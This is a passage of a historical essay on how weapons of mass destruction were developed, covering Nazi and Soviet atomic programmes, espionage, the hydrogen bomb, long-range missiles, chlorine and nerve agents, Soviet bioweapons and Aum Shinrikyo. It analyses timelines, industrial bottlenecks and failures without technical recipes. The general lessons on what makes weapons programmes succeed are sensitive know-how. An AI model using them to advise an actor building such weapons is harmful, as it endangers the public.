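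Germany also failed for over two years to spread a better reactor layout, the lattice, from one laboratory to another. Ord writes that Germany first tried a lattice in February 1945, but Reed describes one that Kurt Diebner's Army group built in the summer of 1942. Diebner's later versions gave the best results in the country, but Heisenberg's group in Berlin kept using layers of uranium plates until late 1944. Walther Gerlach, who ran the programme from January 1944, let the two groups work separately until nearly the end of the war.

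The third error was the American decision to drop the centrifuge. According to Kemp's *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009), the United States led in centrifuge design at first but abandoned the technology while it was still immature. Some Army support continued until January 1944. According to the Nuclear Museum, a German prisoner in the Soviet Union produced an efficient and durable centrifuge in the early 1950s. That was about eight years later, although for most of that time nobody was trying hard to develop one. The decision probably had little effect on the date of the first American bomb, because the plutonium test did not depend on enrichment.

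The delay in developing the centrifuge may have made the bomb harder for other countries to copy, because a centrifuge plant needs far less investment than Oak Ridge did. Kemp's *The End of Manhattan* (2012), recommended in Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), follows the centrifuge from a nearly abandoned wartime method to a leading worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive describes how A. Q. Khan stole the technology, which spread to Pakistan and later to Iran.

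All three errors involved a question that a team thought it had already answered. Ord observes that once a team had measured graphite wrongly, it had little reason to measure it again. The damage then depended on whether anyone outside could correct the mistake. The Americans corrected the British and spies corrected the Soviets, but Germany had no such help.

### Why Germany did not scale up

Even with a correct measurement of graphite, Germany would have needed a far larger programme to build a bomb. The best chance to expand the programme came on 6 June 1942, when Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Heisenberg told him that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer asked what resources the physicists needed, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded they were not serious. He approved a few construction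 projects, including a bunker for a large reactor.

Historians disagree about Heisenberg's reasons. In *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), Klaus Gottstein argues that Heisenberg thought a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years and exceed Germany's wartime means. Gottstein rejects moral scruples, sabotage and incompetence as explanations. He cites a private letter from October 1941 in which Heisenberg dismissed the idea of large-scale destruction by atomic energy as *Phantasterei*, or imagination run wild.

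Others think Heisenberg made a basic scientific mistake. *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, a published letter attacking the historian Mark Walker, claims that Heisenberg calculated that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235. It relies on transcripts from Farm Hall, the English manor where the British held ten German physicists in 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. The writer Thomas Powers believes that Heisenberg knew the right answer and hid it to keep the bomb from Hitler. Holloway mentions an intermediate view, that Heisenberg was not eager to build a bomb and so never made the effort to work out what it required.

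The Farm Hall transcripts count against Powers. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic. Afterwards he was unclear about how much material a bomb would need, which he should have known if he had been hiding the answer. *Bomb Apologetics*, an article about those conversations, treats deliberate restraint as a self-serving story that the physicists devised after they heard the news.

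The other explanations are compatible. If Heisenberg believed that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, that would have been a good reason to think a bomb would take too long and cost too much to build. It would also help explain why Britain, which had Frisch and Peierls's much lower estimate, made the opposite decision.

Whatever its basis, the judgement that a bomb would come too late for Germany was about right. The Americans took two years and ten months from major commitment to first test. If Germany had made a major commitment in June 1942 and kept to the same pace, it would have tested a bomb in April 1945, a few weeks before it surrendered. It would have had to keep that pace with a smaller economy, under constant bombing and without the scientists Hitler had driven out.

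### What Soviet spies supplied

The Soviet programme received far more outside help than the German one. By 1944 Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, had about 3,000 pages of recent intelligence to review, and a later Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 pages. The Soviets learned from reports of March 1943 that natural-uranium reactors would produce plutonium for a bomb. They received information on implosion in 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and they based their first bomb on that design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

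Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's history of the Soviet project, explains that Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where this material came from, so he presented the stolen ideas as his own suggestions. The physicists then did the research for themselves, and many of them admired his scientific intuition. The full extent of the spying is still uncertain. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes had identified a spy named Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years.

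Ord says people often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates two, mostly because the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 rather than in August 1945, when the Americans published the Smyth Report. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. It tested one in August 1949, so his estimate implies a saving of about one and a half to three and a half years.

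Holloway puts more weight than Rhodes on what the Soviets already knew. He argues that they could make good use of the stolen information because their pre-war work had gone a long way towards establishing the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, went further. In *The Khariton version*, he and Smirnov reject the claim that intelligence officers, not physicists, were responsible for the first Soviet bomb. The dispute involves national pride as well as evidence. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Russians were also arguing about whether their country was condemned to catch up by borrowing from the West.

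Rhodes's reasoning probably overstates how much time the Soviets saved by learning about plutonium early. Learning about it 29 months early would save 29 months only if the programme could use all of that time, and until August 1945 it was still doing laboratory work with at most about a thousand people. It also had very little uranium, which a stolen reactor design could not have replaced. In 1945 a Soviet mission to Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Kurchatov said that the find saved a year in building the first reactor. But the detailed bomb design spared the Soviets much of the work that had occupied the best scientists at Los Alamos, so a saving of one to two years still seems plausible.

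Even with these secrets, the Soviets took longer than the Americans to get from a major commitment to a first test. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, and the first test came four years later, compared with two years and ten months for the United States. Kurchatov had aimed for 1947, but his team had to shut down its first plutonium reactor for a year and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

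The Soviet Union was also rebuilding after the loss of 26 or 27 million people, and it had to find its uranium almost from scratch. According to official figures that Holloway cites, the project involved over 600,000 people in 1951. About half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium, mostly in Eastern Europe. The Americans had spent only about 5 per cent of their budget on special materials. Espionage helped the Soviets solve scientific problems, but they still had to build mines and factories.

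### How far the followers lagged

The table uses Ord's dates for the first five nuclear powers. It dates the first Soviet fusion test to 1955 because the bomb the Soviets tested in 1953 used some fusion but got most of its energy from fission. Counting the 1953 test would cut the Soviet fusion lag from three years to one.

| Country | First fission test | Years behind the US | First fusion test | Years behind the US | Years from fission to fusion |
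|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 0 | 1952 | 0 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1955 | 3 | 6 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 | 3 |

The four countries that followed the United States tested their first fission bombs about 11 years after it on average, and their first fusion bombs about 10 years after it. These averages are a poor measure of how long the work takes, because each country started in earnest at a different time. The order also changed between the two weapons, with China testing a fission bomb four years after France but a fusion bomb one year before it.

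Britain's first-hand knowledge of the bomb did not make up for its weaker or later commitment to building one. Britain had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but it tested its own bomb three years after the Soviet Union did.

### What it was worth to know that a bomb was possible

Ord argues that one of the most important secrets was that a bomb could be built. Before 1945 a government could not tell whether building one would take a few years or several decades, and it might spend a fortune without getting a bomb. He compares this to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay.

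An example with invented numbers shows how proof that a bomb works can change a government's decision. Suppose a government values a bomb at 30 units, a programme costs 10, and the government puts the chance of success at 20 per cent. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than the cost, so it does not start. The chance would have to be at least one in three for the programme to break even. If a rival then explodes a bomb and the government raises its estimate to 80 per cent, the expected benefit rises to 24 and the programme is worth starting, even though the government has learned nothing about how to build a bomb. Proof therefore matters most to doubtful governments and makes no difference to one that would have gone ahead anyway.

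Soviet decisions fit this pattern fairly well. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, took over the project in late 1944. He had suspected that the intelligence was a trick to draw the Soviet Union into huge spending on "work which had no future", according to a former intelligence officer's letter quoted in Carnegie Quarterly. Kurchatov had concluded from the MAUD report in late 1942 that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought, but this did not win the project large resources. In May 1945, with the war in Europe over, he and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for his laboratory. The crash programme began two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima.

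Hiroshima also gave Stalin a stronger motive, because it showed him that the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city and might use it to shape the post-war settlement. It raised both the value of a bomb and the estimated chance of success, and we cannot tell from Stalin's decision how much each contributed. The modest request in May suggests that without Hiroshima the programme would have grown slowly for at least another year. Hiroshima would then have sped up the programme by that year, in addition to any time the spies saved, because the stolen designs were of little use until somebody paid for the plants.

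## Did the hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile depend on single breakthroughs?

The atomic bomb required several hard steps of different kinds, so it is difficult to name one of them as the breakthrough. The hydrogen bomb seems to have depended more on one idea. American physicists worked on it from 1942 without finding a workable design, two of them had a new idea in early 1951, and the first full test succeeded in November 1952. A popular story also attributes long-range missiles to a single breakthrough. A caption in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* describes the V-2, the German missile whose development von Braun led, as "a revolutionary breakthrough".

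### Nine years on the wrong design

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei merge into heavier ones. Fusion needs extreme heat. According to Invention & Technology's *What Edward Teller Did*, Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller in September 1941, before anybody had built an atomic bomb, that heating deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, might make it fuse. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, says in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* that Teller made the suggestion in 1942. Perhaps Fermi had the general idea and Teller turned it into a proposal. Either way, Oppenheimer, Teller, Bethe and others were working on it by the summer of 1942.

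Their first design, later known as the Classical Super, was attractive because its explosive power seemed to have no upper limit. A designer who wanted a bigger explosion would just add more deuterium (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*). But calculations kept showing that the design would fail, because fusion would not release enough energy to make up for the energy that escaped (Chadwick, 2026, *The spark of the Super*).

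Neglect does not explain the delay very well. The theoretical division shrank from over thirty scientists to eight in 1946, but Bethe reports an estimate that it spent about half its effort on hydrogen-bomb problems between 1946 and 1949. The physicists also lacked computers fast enough for a realistic calculation. They had nearly finished the mathematics for this calculation by December 1949, but adequate machines became available only in mid-1952.

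After the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb in late January 1950, although nobody knew how to make one. That year Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at Los Alamos, checked part of the design by hand on his own initiative. Bethe (1952), in his *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, notes that Ulam worked separately from the main effort, with only one assistant. Ulam found that Teller's group had made serious errors in 1946 and that the bomb would need far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than they had assumed. Further calculations by Ulam and Fermi that summer revealed more problems. By the autumn the laboratory still had no workable design, despite the president's backing and an enthusiastic staff.

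### The idea of 1951

In February 1951 Ulam proposed a bomb with two separate stages, and Teller thought of a better way for the first stage to act on the second. They described the design in a report dated 9 March. Within a month Teller worked out the other half of the concept, and Frederic de Hoffmann, a younger physicist, checked it. The technical details are still secret.

Bethe thought the new concept was about as surprising as the discovery of fission had been. He argues that more work on the Classical Super would never have led to it, just as anyone searching for nuclear energy before 1939 would have ignored the branch of chemistry in which Hahn discovered fission. Ulam came across his part of the answer while studying fission weapons. Richard Garwin, who helped design the first device, was less impressed, and Chadwick quotes him as saying that Teller "thought of something everyone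 should have known". The two opinions can be reconciled, because fission also seemed obvious afterwards even though physicists had missed it for four years.

Teller and Ulam each eventually claimed credit for the idea. Kenneth Ford, a physicist on the project, paraphrases both men in *Building the H-Bomb*, published by the American Physical Society. Teller told him that Ulam had a dozen ideas a day, nearly all crazy, and that it took Teller to pick out the good one. Ulam told him that Teller could not bear to admit that somebody else had solved a problem he had worked on for years.

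Teller's first published account, in 1955, was more generous. According to Time's *The Work of Many Men*, he singled out Ulam's suggestion and de Hoffmann's calculation. He also admitted he was ashamed that he had let de Hoffmann sign the report on that calculation with Teller's name alone. De Hoffmann had insisted that the suggestion counted for everything and the execution for nothing.

Chadwick collected and averaged the opinions of scientists who had worked on the bomb, which gave Teller 64 per cent of the credit and Ulam 36 per cent, with a spread of 30 points either way. Two of Teller's former students gave him all of it, while another colleague, Bengt Carlson, gave it all to Ulam. Chadwick concedes in a footnote that no professional historian would be foolish enough to turn such opinions into percentages. The spread is probably more informative than the average, because it shows how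 little the participants agreed.

Chadwick's longer paper, *The Teller–Ulam Innovation at 75*, proposes also crediting Fermi, de Hoffmann and Emil Konopinski, a physicist whose earlier report contained some of the same ideas. If five people contributed parts of the solution, the breakthrough was less of a single insight than the name "Teller–Ulam design" suggests. The decisive parts still came together in about two months, after the main problem had gone unsolved for nine years.

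### What the idea could have done without the laboratory

Bethe lists four requirements for a successful hydrogen-bomb programme. The table shows when Los Alamos met each one.

| Requirement | When Los Alamos had it |
|---|---|
| A workable idea | March to April 1951 |
| Enough capable people | Theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950 |
| Efficient fission bombs that designers could adapt | 1950 or 1951 |
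| Fast computers | Two outside machines during 1951, the laboratory's own in early 1952 |

The idea therefore arrived at about the same time as everything else the bomb required. Bethe concludes that having the idea earlier would not have produced a bomb much sooner, since a hydrogen bomb needs a very good fission bomb to ignite it. He was not neutral, as he wrote his account in 1954, in some anger, to answer a book that accused Los Alamos and Oppenheimer of wasting the years after the war. But his case rests largely on when the computers and improved fission bombs became available.

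If Teller and Ulam had had their idea in 1947, four years earlier than they did, the fission bombs still would not have been good enough before early 1950. If the remaining work had then taken the same 20 months it actually took, the first test would have come in the autumn of 1951, about a year ahead of the actual date. It could have come earlier if engineers had done some of that work in advance, or later because the project would have had fewer people and slower machines in 1950.

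A late idea would have mattered much more. If nobody had thought of it until 1955, the laboratory would have had its people, computers and fission bombs ready but could have built only weaker designs with them. The test would have slipped by roughly four years.

The idea also left much work to do. In early 1952, more than half of the laboratory's development work went into hydrogen weapons, and Bethe says the physicists ran into major difficulties with the theoretical design. The country also needed new industrial capacity to liquefy deuterium. Teller had left by then, after arguing with the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, about the test date and who should run the project. Garwin thought the work would have taken longer if Teller had stayed, because Teller could not stop adding ideas. Chadwick gives Bradbury and Marshall Holloway, who led the engineering, most of the credit for getting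 the device built.

The device, code-named Mike, exploded in the Pacific on 1 November 1952 with the force of more than 10 million tons of TNT, or 10 megatons. Its refrigeration equipment brought its weight to about 80 tons, and no aircraft could have dropped it. In the terms used for penicillin, Mike was the proof, and the first usable version came later.

### The Soviet route to the same idea

Soviet physicists arrived at a similar design about three years after Teller and Ulam. Klaus Fuchs, the spy at Los Alamos, had given Moscow a detailed account of American hydrogen-bomb research, but only up to 1946. Bethe argued that this information was irrelevant at best, because it described the older design, the Classical Super. Teller replied that the old and new designs were not so different, and that Fuchs had himself worked on a scheme containing an early version of one of the key concepts.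 Wellerstein and Geist point out that the argument was also political, because if Bethe was right, Oppenheimer had been sensible not to support Teller's early schemes.

An article on the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) supports Bethe's view, and adds that if anyone gave the secret away, it was the people who insisted on testing as early as possible. American scientists did learn a good deal about the Soviet bomb of August 1953 by analysing its fallout, but that does not prove that Soviet scientists learned the American design from the Mike test.

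The 1953 bomb was a different invention, which Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, called the "layer cake". It released about 400 kilotons, roughly a fifth of it from fusion. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* describes the layer cake as an original Soviet invention based on ideas by Sakharov and Vitaly Ginzburg, but treats the origin of the later two-stage bomb as a puzzle. Goncharov's *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) says that espionage helped the early Soviet theorists, but that they developed many important ideas independently.

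Wellerstein and Geist disagree with American experts, who have usually dismissed the layer cake as a dead end. Soviet designers tried to enlarge it to the megaton range, and by mid-1954 they understood how hard that would be without using large amounts of expensive material. Their first design for a two-stage bomb then used a layer cake as the second stage. They seem to have worked their way towards the two-stage idea through a related weapon. Yet one participant, Lev Feoktistov, remembered the new ideas arriving "suddenly like light in a dark kingdom", and they were rumoured to have come from Sakharov, Yakov Zeldovich or both. The Soviets tested the two-stage design on 22 November 1955.

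Chadwick writes that Britain also made comparable progress independently. If so, Teller and Ulam were not the only people who could have had the idea. Well-staffed teams with working fission bombs seem to have found it within a few years of looking seriously. But after the Mike test, the later teams had reason to believe that a solution existed, while the Americans in 1950 had no such reason.

### Castle Bravo

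The Americans still misunderstood important parts of their invention three years after they thought of it. In March 1954 they exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test, part of a series intended to turn the Mike design into a deliverable weapon. They expected a yield of 5 megatons according to Ord, or 6 according to Nielsen (2026) in *Which Future?*. The actual yield was about 15 megatons, two and a half to three times the prediction.

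The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers had assumed that the heavier one would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the lighter one. Nielsen writes that more than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure from the unexpected fallout, and that the number of deaths is disputed. The Bravo designers got a central number badly wrong despite having more knowledge and time than the scientists who calculated during the war that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Ord also uses the error to question how far anyone should have trusted that calculation.

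The hydrogen bomb therefore depended on a breakthrough, in the sense of an advance that removes the main obstacle. Thirteen months of top-priority work before March 1951 had not fixed the Classical Super, and nearly every informed scientist accepted the new concept within weeks. The concept was decisive in 1951 because the laboratory already had most of what it needed to act on it, and it would have been of little use in 1942.

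### Rockets before the armies

The basic theory of long-range rockets was available half a century before anyone built an intercontinental one. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the central equation in 1903. It gives the speed a rocket gains, ignoring gravity and air resistance:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an exhaust speed of 2.5 kilometres per second. A rocket that weighs three times as much full as empty gains 2.5 × ln 3, or about 2.7 kilometres per second. An intercontinental missile needs about 7, for which the full rocket would have to weigh some 16 times as much as the empty one. The equation told engineers what they needed, which was faster exhaust, lighter structures, or several stages that drop away as they run out of fuel. It did not tell them how to build any of these.

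Robert Goddard, an American physicist, launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and it flew for about two and a half seconds. Hermann Oberth, working in the German-speaking world, published a book on space rockets in 1923 that inspired many amateurs. German enthusiasts founded a Society for Space Travel in 1927, which von Braun joined as a student, and Soviet enthusiasts formed similar groups in 1931. These groups built small rockets with little money, and none came close to building a useful weapon.

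### What the German Army added

The German Army began paying for von Braun's research in 1932. It set up its own engineering staff and workshops for rockets, partly for secrecy and partly because no competent company was interested. The main sponsor was Karl Becker, an artillery officer who rose to the top of Army Ordnance, the branch responsible for weapons. An unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare attributes his success to his competence, his enthusiasm for the Nazis and the high standing of artillery officers after the First World War. It also says officers like him combined technical skill with disastrously short-sighted strategy.

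In *The Rocket and the Reich*, Michael Neufeld, a historian at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, treats the V-2 as the product of this state organisation. He emphasises the construction in 1936 and 1937 of Peenemünde, the research centre on the Baltic coast. Bringing research and development together there made guided missiles possible even though Germany was short of materials and scientists. In his account, the programme's leaders accepted the Nazi regime and agreed to the widespread use of slave labour, although the programme had not begun as a Nazi project.

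Goddard's career supports Neufeld's view. He had a lead of several years over the Germans and many of the same ideas, but he worked with a handful of assistants, and his rockets never rose much above 2.5 kilometres. Peenemünde's third V-2 launch, on 3 October 1942, reached an altitude of 50 miles (80 kilometres) and a range of 120 miles, according to Spaceline's *History of Rocketry Chapter 4*. The comparison is imperfect, since Goddard was also secretive and reluctant to work with others. But a gap that large is hard to explain by one missing idea. The Germans had to solve problems of engines, guidance and supersonic flight together, which required test stands, wind tunnels and a large staff.

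Government support was not always helpful. After the successful launch, Hitler set up a committee to manage development, and von Braun later complained that it lacked scientific judgement and held the weapon back. The first attacks came on 8 September 1944, almost two years after that launch. At the time, the V-2 was a poor weapon for its price. Smithsonian Magazine (2020) notes that it cost at least ten times as much to manufacture as the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb, and could hit only a target as large as a city. Germany launched about 3,000 V-2s, compared with 22,000 V-1s.

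### Did the V-2 cost more than the atomic bomb?

Ord writes that Germany spent more on the V-2 than the United States did on the Manhattan Project, and takes this as evidence that German industry could have built an atomic bomb. He gives no source for the spending claim, and the available figures conflict. According to *A4*, an undated web page, developing the V-2 cost at least $2 billion in 1944 dollars, which would be more than the roughly $1.76 billion the United States had spent on the Manhattan Project by August 1945.

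The same page gives production as 6,084 missiles at $17,877 each, or only $109 million in total. Development would then have cost about 18 times as much as producing the missiles, which is possible but surprising. Manteuffel (2019), in the rocketry mailing list *arocket Digest V7 #93*, claims that the entire V-2 project cost less than the $512 million gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, though neither source is strong.

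Somebody may have mistaken Reichsmarks for dollars. At the official pre-war rate of 2.5 Reichsmarks to the dollar, 2 billion Reichsmarks would be $800 million, less than half of what the Manhattan Project cost. Ord's statement is therefore doubtful, at least in absolute terms, although the burden on Germany may have been similar because its economy was much smaller. Money is also a bad measure of a programme that relied on slave labour. *A4* reports that 20,000 slave labourers built 95 per cent of the missiles in the last seven months of the war.

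Ord's inference about German industry still partly holds after the correction. Even $800 million would have been well above the $464 million that the Americans spent on Hanford and Los Alamos together. Germany might have been able to pay for a plutonium bomb, but it would still have needed a working reactor and scientists who could work out implosion.

### From the V-2 to the R-7

After the war, both superpowers started from German rocket work. In July 1945 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff created Project Overcast to temporarily employ 350 German specialists, according to another article on Weapons and Warfare. Soviet engineers under Sergei Korolev, who had led an amateur rocket group in Moscow in the early 1930s, first copied the V-2 and then built larger missiles of their own.

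The Soviet government approved the R-7, the first intercontinental missile, in 1954. Korolev's team designed it to carry a very heavy bomb, an enlarged layer cake that the physicists later abandoned for the two-stage design. Its first launch, in May 1957, failed. On 21 August an R-7 flew more than 6,000 kilometres to the Kamchatka peninsula, but its dummy warhead broke up as it fell through the atmosphere, so the engineers still had to work out how to bring one down intact. In October a modified R-7 put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit.

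Ord dates the first American intercontinental missile to 1959 and the first Soviet one to 1960, although the Soviet missile flew first. His dates fit the years the missiles entered service. Using the first flight instead would date the Soviet missile about three years earlier.

No single breakthrough accounts for the intercontinental missile. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation came 54 years before the R-7 flew, and Goddard's first liquid-fuelled launch came 31 years before it. Progress sped up when the German Army started to pay for rocket development in 1932, and again when the superpowers gave missiles high priority in the 1950s. The hydrogen bomb contributed to the superpowers' decision because early missiles were likely to miss by kilometres. That made them a poor way to deliver an ordinary atomic bomb, but a megaton warhead could destroy a city even with a miss that large.

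## How were chemical and biological weapons developed?

Germany's first large gas attack relied on an existing industry, whereas the atomic bomb and the long-range missile required new ones. On 22 April 1915, seven months after the army began to consider chemical weapons, German troops released about 150 tons of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) calls this the first use of a weapon of mass destruction.

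### Seven months to Ypres

Germany entered the First World War with the world's strongest chemical industry. Its companies made almost 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes, and the largest of them had about a thousand chemists working on dyes and drugs. The industry already handled poisons that would become war gases, including chlorine, which waterworks used as a disinfectant, and phosgene, which dye makers used. The war left factories idle, because a German export ban and the British blockade cut the dye makers off from most of their customers. By October 1914 some dye makers were looking for military work.

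Meanwhile, the army was stuck in the trenches. Friedrich and James think Max Bauer, an officer at the Supreme Army Command, probably suggested chemical weapons in September 1914. His chief, Erich von Falkenhayn, set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers. Its first two products were irritants, and both failed in battle. Falkenhayn then asked for something lethal.

Fritz Haber, who proposed chlorine, had joined the committee after it started. He directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin, and his process for making ammonia let Germany keep producing explosives when the blockade stopped nitrate imports. The historian Florian Schmaltz, in an interview with Nachrichten aus der Chemie (2015), says that another chemist, Walther Nernst, was the first to propose chemical weapons. Haber's main contribution was probably organisation. Szöllösi-Janze, in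 *The Scientist as Expert*, describes him as a mediator who got politicians, generals, industrialists and scientists to work together.

The German army skipped most of the testing. It abandoned a trial near Cologne in January 1915 because the gas was too dangerous, and decided to try it in battle instead. Most senior officers, including Falkenhayn, distrusted the idea, but two generals in Flanders supported it. The troops called off seven attempts because the wind was unfavourable. The eighth reportedly killed about 1,000 people and injured about 5,000, and the Allied troops panicked. The Germans could not take full advantage because the high command had doubted the weapon and kept too few reserves ready.

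The major commitment to gas came after its first use, whereas the major commitment to the atomic bomb came almost three years before its first use. Before Ypres, Haber's institute worked mainly on explosives and substitutes for scarce materials, although it did some research on irritants. It switched to gas in the first half of 1915, but Friedrich and James say the surviving records do not show exactly when. It then grew to about 1,500 staff in 1917 and 2,000 by the end of the war. The historian Fritz Stern called it a kind of forerunner of the Manhattan Project, though that project's workforce was about 60 times as large at its peak.

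All this research seems to have produced few new ideas. Haber told Allied investigators that chemists had already synthesised and studied every important poison of the war before 1914. The attack at Ypres therefore required no breakthrough, and preparing it took only seven months because the chemical industry had spent decades on the earlier steps for other reasons.

Countries with weaker industries took longer to respond. Britain made about a tenth as much chlorine as Germany, and its military authorities needed two months just to find a supplier. Its first gas attack came in September 1915, five months after Ypres, with three-quarters of the gas that the generals had ordered. Mustard gas took far longer to put into production than to identify. The Germans first fired it on the night of 12 July 1917, and the British knew what it was by 16 July, but by Friedrich and James's account, the French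 did not start producing it until July 1918. In 1917 Haber had advised against using mustard gas unless Germany could win the war within a year, because he expected its enemies to catch up by then.

Gas was also a disappointing weapon. Germany had supplied masks to its entire Western Front by the end of January 1916, and the Allies developed their own. Gas injured 1.3 million soldiers during the war and killed about 90,000, less than 1 per cent of the total of at least 10 million deaths.

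### An accident in pesticide research

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for new pesticides. On 23 December 1936, a spilled drop of the compound constricted his pupils and made it hard for him to breathe. According to *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a medical review, a 1935 ordinance required the company to report the discovery to the German War Office.

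Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that dangerous new weapons usually arise when better understanding directs a search, rather than by chance. Tabun partly contradicts him, since its effect on people came as a surprise. However, Schrader was searching systematically for substances that kill insects, and some of these also kill people. His team found sarin, a more toxic nerve agent, two years later. In 1952 the British chemist Ranajit Ghosh prepared an insecticide that became the prototype for another family of nerve agents. Even without the accidental discovery of tabun, pesticide research would probably have led somebody to nerve agents before long.

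Turning tabun into a weapon took much longer. After 1933 the Nazi government built up three army centres for chemical warfare research, which employed more than 1,000 people (Schmaltz, 2017, *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany*). IG Farben was responsible for over 75 per cent of the poison-gas capacity planned at the outbreak of war, according to Nuremberg trial records in the Mazal Library, an online Holocaust archive. A company executive testified at Nuremberg that the army ordered a tabun plant on 7 September 1939, and that the idea of building it at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, came that December (Mazal Library). Schmaltz says nerve agents were ready for use in the summer of 1942.

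| Weapon | Discovery | Official start | Ready for use | Time from official start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | Long before the war | Committee, September 1914 | April 1915 | 7 months |
| Tabun | December 1936 | Order for a plant, September 1939 | Summer 1942 | Nearly 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | December 1938 (fission) | Top priority, September 1942 | August 1945 | 2 years 11 months |

Tabun took about as long to develop as the atomic bomb, counting from the official start of each program, even though Schrader had already made tabun in 1936. Chlorine was faster because factories were already producing it, while IG Farben had to build and staff a hazardous new plant for tabun during the war.

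Concentration camp prisoners did much of the dangerous work at Dyhernfurth. Schmaltz describes how they made tabun and filled shells with too little protection, and how accidents injured them and sometimes killed people, including German workers. BASF, which was once part of IG Farben, acknowledges on its web page *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B* that an IG Farben operating company produced tabun and sarin at the site.

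*Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents* estimates that Germany produced at least 12,000 tons of tabun but only 60 tons of sarin. The published interview with Schmaltz gives "over twelve tonnes" of nerve agents, which is probably a slip for twelve thousand. Germany had known about sarin, the better weapon, since 1938, but seven years and strong military interest were not enough to get it into large-scale production.

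Germany never used its nerve agents in battle. Schmaltz says that by the summer of 1942 the Allies controlled the air and were threatening to retaliate, and most German civilians had no adequate masks. He adds that the Allies were shocked to learn of the new weapons in 1944. Their intelligence services had missed a major weapon for almost eight years after its discovery, including about two years when it was ready for use.

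### The Soviet biological programme

Biological weapons use microbes, or toxins that living things produce, to cause disease. The Soviet Union had the largest programme in history. It began in the 1920s and expanded in the early 1970s, when the leadership wanted to apply new genetic engineering methods. Much of this work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that operated under the cover of a civilian biotechnology organisation. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, said the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. His figure is hard to verify, but even half that number would be 15 times the staff of Haber's institute.

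The results were modest for a programme of this size. Soviet factories could produce large amounts of older agents such as anthrax, but Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe few new weapons coming out of the genetic research. The programme also killed at least 66 people in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

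The results were poor partly because the Soviet Union had few geneticists when it suddenly needed many. For decades the Communist Party had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Secrecy was another reason. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that it kept Soviet scientists from learning from each other. She describes a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that took years to reproduce a weapon other Soviet scientists had already developed, even though it received written procedures and experienced staff from elsewhere in the programme.

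### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best-documented case of a private group trying to make such weapons. It was rich, and several members had scientific training. Seiichi Endo, who led its biological work, had been a graduate student at Kyoto University. From 1990 the cult tried repeatedly to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but as far as investigators know, it killed nobody with either. Scientists later identified its anthrax as a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals.

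The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, but the plant it had built to make sarin in bulk never worked properly. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), concluded that chemical weapons are probably easier than biological ones for a group like this.

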